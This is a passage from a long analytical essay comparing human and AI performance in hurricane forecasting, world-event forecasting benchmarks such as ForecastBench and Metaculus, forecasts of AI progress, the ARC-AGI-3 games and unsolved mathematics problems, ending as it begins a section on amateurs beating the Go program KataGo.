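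The following month, conventional models initially forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly forecast a track towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so there is little Atlantic evidence from that year.

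### Choosing between models: Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 storm. Four days earlier, the National Hurricane Center had forecast a path over western Jamaica that was only about 13 miles off. In WeatherNation's *Atlantic Hurricane Season Closes Near Normal*, the centre's director says its forecasts of Melissa's strength beat every model at nearly every lead time and gave almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. The centre had never before forecast that a storm so weak at the time would become a Category 5 hurricane.

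The GFS repeatedly forecast that Melissa would turn out to sea. Its five-day forecasts misplaced the storm by an average of more than 500 miles, according to Gizmodo. The forecasters had to give the GFS little weight to get the track right, even though it was the National Weather Service's main model.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose two models have typical errors of 60 and 120 miles, and their errors are unrelated. If a forecaster gives the better model a share w of the weight, the typical error of the blend is

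√(w² × 60² + (1 − w)² × 120²)

Weighting the models equally gives an error of 67 miles, which is worse than using the better model alone. Giving the better model 80% of the weight reduces the error to 54 miles, so even the poor model helps if it gets the right weight.

A program can also combine forecasts from several models. Over 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as good as the best consensus aids. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the National Hurricane Center added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids only in 2026, so the forecasters' lead over the consensus aid HCCA in 2025 may partly reflect their access to that model. But weights based on past performance can be wrong for a particular storm. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says that specialists use their experience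 to decide which models best capture each storm, and then blend them.

Forecasters did this well for Hurricane Melissa, but one storm isn't enough to tell how often they do. In the same year, they badly underestimated how fast Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it hit southern Mexico.

Forecasters also keep the official forecast steady, which average errors don't measure. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track was more accurate overall but jumped around between runs. The NHC moved its forecast gradually east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner than DeepMind's did. According to Local 10, the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency because officials have to decide on evacuations and other costly precautions while the forecast is still changing.

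## Forecasting world events and AI progress

People who forecast wars, elections and interest rates have no physical laws to rely on, as hurricane forecasters do, and for a long time hardly anyone scored them, whereas hurricane forecasters are scored every season. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how much respected analysts disagreed about the cold war, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* Many experts also made predictions too vague to check. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes Tetlock's remedy, which was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait.

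Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 27,000 forecasts made over about two decades by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the expert gave each a probability. As a group, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three answers the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big idea, but they did not beat formal statistical models.

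Some people do forecast well. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% or so superforecasters and put them in teams. A 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Their usual method is partly statistical, since they start from a base rate and adjust it a little for what is unusual about the present.

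Most of these contests use the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions, gives 80% to whichever answer she thinks likelier, and is right on nine. Her score is (9 × 0.2² + 0.8²) / 10, or 0.10. If she had said 90% every time, she would have scored 0.09. At 99% she would have scored 0.098, because her one mistake would have added almost a full point to the sum before dividing by ten.

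### People and AI systems on ForecastBench

An AI forecaster is usually a large language model with software that lets it search the news, look up data and combine several drafts of a forecast. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani, Tetlock and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuing test of such systems. A new round of 500 questions opens every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and reports of armed conflict.

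The other half are market questions, taken from websites where people bet on events or forecast them. Examples in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* include whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties between June and September 2025, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The two halves count equally towards the final score.

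The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts were due (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). On the 57 settled market questions from the human round, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173, where a negative score means they beat the market.

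In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

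The institute attached large caveats. The comparison with people from 2024 depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. A small test can also miss a real difference. The human score on market questions, which are supposed to need more judgement, is based on only 57 questions.

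### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026, ten of its Pro Forecasters, who have some of the best records on the site, answered 99 questions that the bots also answered. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus hid the Pros' answers from the bots, then compared the Pros' pooled forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on other questions.

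The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the difference between the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave the actual outcome. If the Pros give the outcome 60% and the bots give it 49%, the bots score about −20. The table combines figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with those for the latest season from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

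| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 (implied by the p-value) |

The Pros have led the bots in every season, but their latest lead of 0.26 points per question is like giving an outcome 60% when the bots give it 59.8%. With a p-value of 0.935, that lead is no evidence that the Pros were better. The true gap could be several points in either direction, so the result doesn't prove a tie either.

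The individual results still favour people. In spring, nine of the ten Pros scored higher than every bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus warns that rankings of individuals depend more on luck than the team comparison does. In spring, the bots led by 3.5 points on numerical questions but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple choice. These samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. Most bots are also much worse than the best ones, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.

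In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. Questions in the cup included the price of Brent crude and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship would infect at least five people who had not been passengers. Hindustan Times notes that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best and that the contest covers only four months. Entrants earned more points the longer their forecasts stayed close to the right answer, which must help a bot that can update at any hour. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such wins "exhibition results", although its author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

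### Good Judgment's objections

The company Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments, charities and businesses, so its income depends on clients believing that human forecasters still add something. In *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the parity announcement, the company complains that the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a human score frozen in 2024. It adds that the superforecasters behind that score worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally collaborate and update, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals.

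The Metaculus contests largely address the complaint about the frozen baseline. Good Judgment itself praised them for keeping the human benchmark up to date, and cited the Pros' large lead. That lead lasted until mid-2025 but almost disappeared in the next two contests, whose results came out after Good Judgment wrote.

The complaint about working alone is harder to settle, because neither contest has tested whether a team of superforecasters who argue with each other and update for weeks would beat the best AI. ForecastBench's human score is the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's work pointed out that a crowd's median is usually more accurate than any one member. The human score therefore already includes one benefit of working together, though Cassi's system also pools several models. The institute planned a new round with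 superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

Good Judgment's complaint about the questions seems right to me only in part, if "right" means that it shows people are ahead.

ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can use sports or climate records for these. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far tend to have short deadlines. Dominus also found that about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence of how well AI forecasts new problems with little data. But nobody has published a good test showing that people are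 better at those problems. Good Judgment says that language models have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, though it acknowledges that the sample is small.

### Copying the market

Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that AI systems may simply be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

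Dominus tested this by calculating what a forecaster would score by submitting the displayed market price unchanged. On ForecastBench's published scale, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores about 50, this forecaster would get 70.9. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so almost all of their apparent skill came from the market, and they would have done better by copying the price exactly. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price.

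Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Copying the market price can't explain either result, because even the market's later price, on the day forecasts were due, would have scored only 72.3. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, no entry beat the displayed price by a statistically significant margin, but these two came closest, and each result would be significant if tested alone. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The complaint about copying is therefore fair for most AI entries but not for Cassi, the one at the centre of the dispute.

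Profits on prediction markets are another sign that some systems do more than copy, because a trader can't profit by simply agreeing with the market price. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi. Hindustan Times ranks this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but with so many traders, some of the most successful will have been very lucky. The company FutureSearch had a more modest gain, with its $100,000 portfolio growing by 6% since June.

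### The Federal Reserve and Silicon Valley Bank

Good Judgment's main evidence that people can improve on the market comes from forecasts of US interest rates. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024, without access to later information. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Fed cut rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

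This one success is very weak evidence of skill. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters improved on its Brier score by 0.08², or 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, they would have scored 1 and the market about 0.85, which is worse by 0.15. Moving from 92% to 100% therefore improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 96%, and it takes many meetings to tell whether a forecaster can recognise such cases. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, which would be much better evidence than a single meeting.

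After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Fed had not signalled that it would stop, and it did raise rates again. If this was skill, it was skill at seeing that a situation is less new than it looks, which is the opposite of what defenders of human judgement usually have in mind. The weaker bail judges failed to see this after an unrelated defendant's violent crime.

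Good Judgment argues that an AI tied to market prices can't avoid such swings, because its forecast moves with the market. That applies to the system in the Financial Times test, but other AI forecasters do a lot of their own research. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Its author now thinks that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take them too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, so it needs fewer shortcuts.

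### Underestimating AI progress

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* supports human forecasters by quoting Warren Hatch, who runs the organization. He told the New York Times that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data are sparse and conditions are changing. But the best human forecasters also looked backward when they forecast AI progress, a fast-changing subject.

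In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had been more optimistic than most about the first two items in the table. The task-length measure comes from the research group METR, which rates each task by how long it would take a person.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
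| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
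| AI solving a famous open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered in December 2024. One example of what would count in their question was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems published in 2000. Less than two years after the researchers answered, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he believed that finding new insights might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. This causal explanation was plausible, but it moved his forecast away from what happened.

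Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters also did well on a test of AI research skills, but were 20 points too low on a test of hacking. A recent surprise had helped them. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% on FrontierMath at the end of 2024, already above the median of earlier forecasts for the end of 2025. People who answered after seeing that score gave much higher forecasts.

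Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar split on Metaculus, where people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

### Trend lines, insiders and base rates

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. Company leaders can see models before anyone else, so their success may owe more to information than to judgement. They also have an obvious interest in promising a lot, which could have made them the worst forecasters in another period.

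Trend lines also did well if people chose the right one. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether this would last or progress would return to its earlier, slower pace. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Flu forecasters face a similar choice between years of seasonal records and last week's figure.

People also wrongly extended the trend by adding a fixed number of points each year instead of multiplying the score. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, adding two points a year gives 12% after four more years, while doubling the score each year gives 64%.

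Predictions about AI forecasting allow a small, direct comparison between human judgement and a statistical trend. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a straight line through earlier results had pointed to parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The announcement that AI had likely reached parity came in July 2026. The trend's prediction was closer than any group's, although parity is slightly easier to reach than a win. The superforecasters were also closer than the experts on this question, so Todd's ranking doesn't hold everywhere.

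A trend on a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular projections with OpenAI's data on how its own staff used AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either METR's trend or the scenario *AI 2027* implied. Todd, using a wider set of measures, thinks that events moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in that scenario, which would make it one of the most accurate forecasts. The two disagree partly because they measure different things, and a forecaster who extends a trend can't tell from the trend alone whether it still reflects what people care about.

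### One miss or a faulty method?

Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, gives two explanations for the repeated failure. The first, which some experts hold, is that nothing is wrong with the forecasters' method. Even a perfect forecaster will see 5% chances come true one time in twenty, and all measures of AI progress tend to rise together. If someone gives a 5% chance to each of five independent AI milestones, the odds against all five happening are about 3 million to one. But if all five depend on whether the faster trend continues, the chance is 5%, so a long list of failures may be the result of a single piece of bad luck.

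Others suspect that the superforecasters' usual method suits most subjects but not AI progress. The Millennium problems show how it could fail. People had solved one of the seven in 26 years, which suggests a chance of about 4% a year. A forecaster who started from that rate and adjusted slightly for recent progress might well say 5%. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave that same chance to AI solving one that year. But the old rate measured how often human mathematicians succeeded, so it was of little use for predicting the success of a new kind of problem-solver whose abilities were growing quickly.

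The second explanation seems more convincing, though the evidence can't rule out the first. Bad luck should not keep causing errors in the same direction after forecasters have had a chance to correct for them, and Astral Codex Ten says top forecasters have been too slow every year. The 5% forecast also came after two years of faster progress. Todd began trusting the faster trend at the end of 2025 and says his forecasts then improved. On AI progress, people who reasoned from one big idea, that more computing power reliably produces more capable AI, did better than people who used the method that had beaten such thinkers in Tetlock's studies.

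AI forecasters made the same mistake as the superforecasters, so human judgement did not lose to statistical models here. The reason may also have been the same. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard instructions, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

### Conditional, causal and long-range forecasts

Decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions, which are harder, such as how likely a recession is if the opposition wins the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones, about a year before Astral Codex Ten discussed the matter in November 2026. The researchers expect gradual improvement but still think top superforecasters are better, and they are preparing a new test.

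Even a correct conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a downturn before the election. The opposition wins 80% of the time if there is a downturn and 40% of the time if there isn't. The chance of a recession the following year is 70% after a downturn and 20% otherwise, whoever wins. The correct conditional forecast is then a 53% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 33% if it loses, even though the election result has no effect on the economy.

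A forecaster can remove this illusion by comparing victory and defeat separately for each state of the economy. With ten yes-or-no conditions, there are 1,024 combinations to consider, which is impractical for a person but feasible for an AI. The method works only if someone has thought of the conditions that matter. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times, which is impossible with a real election.

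Long-range forecasts are the hardest to check. Astral Codex Ten identifies only one study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, and it covers only human forecasters. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Testing a current model on past events by telling it to ignore the outcomes doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score when models were only told to ignore them.

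Waiting to see whether a forecast was right is no use for the largest risks. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes, from a thousand deaths upwards. The smaller disasters would allow some scoring and might reveal something about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These figures could be too low if they rest on the same underestimate of AI progress that made earlier forecasts wrong. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that telling an AI forecaster to assume faster progress doesn't solve the problem, because the forecaster just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what faster progress would change.

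## Unfamiliar games and problems: untrained people against AI agents

Forecasters have to wait for events to show whether they were right, but someone in an unfamiliar place can often try something and see what happens. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests this kind of experimenting with 135 small computer games that have no instructions and no stated goal. In March 2026, people who had never seen the games solved all of them, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. Experimenting looked like one of people's safer advantages over models, and these results were strong evidence for it, but by November one model had scored 100%.

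ARC-AGI-3 is the third in a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The first two use static puzzles, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. Models took less time to do well on ARC-AGI-2, although it is harder. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

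### Learning a game with no rules

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and then sees how the grid changes. The first level is easy and teaches the basic moves, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

Ying and colleagues use the term "world model induction" to mean that people act on a rough model of an unfamiliar environment and revise it as they learn. Suppose a player pushes a red square against a blue one from the side, and the blue one doesn't move. She thinks blue squares are either walls or blocks that move only when pushed from below. Pushing from the side again would fail in both cases and teach her nothing, but one push from below would show which they are.

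Choosing tests well saves a lot of moves. If 64 sets of rules are equally likely and each test rules out half of those remaining, six tests identify the right one, whereas checking the sets one at a time could take 63.

The no-free-lunch results still apply, so nobody could learn this fast without useful assumptions to start from. The ARC-AGI-3 games are new to everyone, but they are built around assumptions that people share, such as that objects persist, fall and collide, and that some objects pursue goals. The games leave out words, numbers and cultural symbols, which would have helped a language model.

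### What the human score means

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game at a testing centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that "humans can solve 100%" is true because of how the games were selected, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. If each tester has a 30% chance of solving a game, the game has an 85% chance of being kept, even though most people would fail to solve it.

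The score depends on how many actions a player needs. At launch, the foundation compared an AI with the second-best of the ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI would score (10/100)², or 1%. An AI that needed 20 actions would score 25%. In practice, the foundation stops an AI once it has used five times the human's actions on a level, so the AI that needed 100 would be stopped after 50 and score nothing.

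Later levels count more toward the score. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An AI that finishes the whole game with twice the human's actions scores 25%. An AI can therefore get a low score because it used many actions, even if it finished the game.

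In April the foundation made the comparison easier for AI agents by changing the human baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player among those who completed it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single lucky run could set the old baseline. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 15, an AI that needed 20 would now score 56% instead of 25%. The change can't explain the later rise in scores, because the models from March still scored 0.5% or less under the new rules.

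Neither baseline is the average person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games. The other 110 games are private and harder, so the average person would probably score lower on them.

### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows scores on private games. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes with each move. A provider adapter uses the AI company's own software to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

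| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | Below 1% | |
| 9 July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

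The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's account of the results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* dates the 100% to 17 November. It doesn't specify the setup for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but its figures for the other recent models match those models' adapter runs.

The most widely quoted comparison in September was between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different setups. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise for two months.

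GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It reduced each game to a short set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. On this test, an AI now learns new rules in fewer moves than most people do. The score doesn't count thinking time or money. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098 for 55 games, about $475 each, while the foundation paid its testers roughly $20 for each game they solved.

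### Why memory changed the scores

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before every move. In the blue-square example, the player would be walking around the block without remembering why.

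The harness also cut the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids. One late level in a public game takes a person about 50 actions, so the start of a level could be cut from the record before the model finished that level.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and old material was summarised instead of deleted, and it produced only a sixth as much text. GPT-6 Astra's results on the private games fit the same explanation. In the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored over 98% at both settings, and TNW reports 96.7% with no reasoning effort. A model seems to need much less reasoning before each move when its earlier reasoning is kept.

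The human testers kept their memories between moves, so the adapter runs are the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing different companies' models. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet instead accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not software built with knowledge of the test.

He has good reason to exclude such software. On one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% unaided and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built while studying three of the other games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had supplied part of the skill through the harness, and that part didn't transfer to the second game.

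Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a more general approach that closely resembles Ying and colleagues' account of people. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Older models scored about 99% this way on the public games. But the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, whereas each human tester got one attempt.

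### New skill or a familiar kind of game?

The rise could mean that AI models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules in general, or that they have practised on so many similar games that ARC-AGI-3 is no longer unfamiliar. The foundation believes something like this practice happened with its earlier tests. When it ran Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours in the way those puzzles do, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours. A company could get a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, without seeing the private test puzzles.

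For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation released only 25 of the 135 games and deliberately made the private ones different. This prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from training on games of the same kind. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public.

Witness, a private test that Guanghan Ning built from other interactive puzzle games, allows a partial check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with two other models, one of which was well behind it on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been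 trained on this genre of game.

Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by much less.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A model trained only to recognise this genre shouldn't have improved on Witness at all, and a model with a purely general improvement should have gained about as much there as on ARC-AGI-3. It is harder to say how the two combine in GPT-6 Astra and later models, because the Witness results for Opus 5 came before them. Ying and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2025, when they called for games whose underlying structure keeps changing, so that practice on old games helps less. The people in the comparison weren't entirely untrained either,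 since many must have played video games.

The games are also much tidier than most new situations. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and that GPT-6 Astra's result is not proof of human-level general intelligence. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, and the screen shows when a player has won. In most games, a mistake does no lasting harm because the player can restart the level. The loan officer whose town is about to lose its factory can make a few small loans to see what happens, but she can't undo them, and if one borrower defaults, she won't know whether the loss of the factory was the reason.

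### Problems nobody had solved

Mathematics offers a harder kind of novelty, since nobody can have trained a model on a proof that didn't exist yet. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) describes a proof of a 1957 conjecture, which researchers at Google and the University of Illinois obtained from the model Gemini 4 Carbon with minimal human involvement. This is direct evidence against the claim that AI can't go beyond its data. The conjecture says that any solid with no dents or holes can be covered by at most eight smaller copies of itself. A cube needs all eight, because it has eight corners and no smaller copy can cover two of them. Mathematicians had settled the flat version by 1955, but the solid one had stayed open for almost 70 years.

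In 2026 AI also solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences objects in Nakanune.ru that AI has so far solved only problems that people had set. The objection is fair, and it limits what we can conclude from the proofs. People chose these conjectures, stated them exactly and had often spent decades finding out which approaches failed. In a new situation, much of the work is deciding what the problem is.

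A proof is also unusual because a computer can check it. A second AI system translated the proof about covering solids into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. With a reliable checker, a solver can succeed even if nearly all its attempts are wrong, because the checker identifies a correct one and the failures use only computing time. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 500 is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

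If the loan officer asked an AI for 500 plans, she would have no such checker. She would have to pick one before knowing whether it worked, and the borrowers would bear the consequences. *ARC-AGI-3* says more generally that reasoning models can automate work where they have enough background knowledge and get exact feedback on whether their answers are correct. The games fall between these two cases, since they give clear feedback but each attempt uses up moves.

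Without a checker, small errors also add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 50 right is 22%. People make mistakes too, so any comparison between people and AI agents depends on how often each notices a mistake in time to correct it.

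## Amateurs who beat superhuman Go programs

By 2023 a strong amateur Go player had won 14 of 15 games against a program that top professionals could not normally beat. The amateur made the program lose by deliberately steering it into positions that had hardly come up in its training.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board wins. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it, and connected stones share their liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, became the strongest publicly available Go program.

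### How KataGo learns

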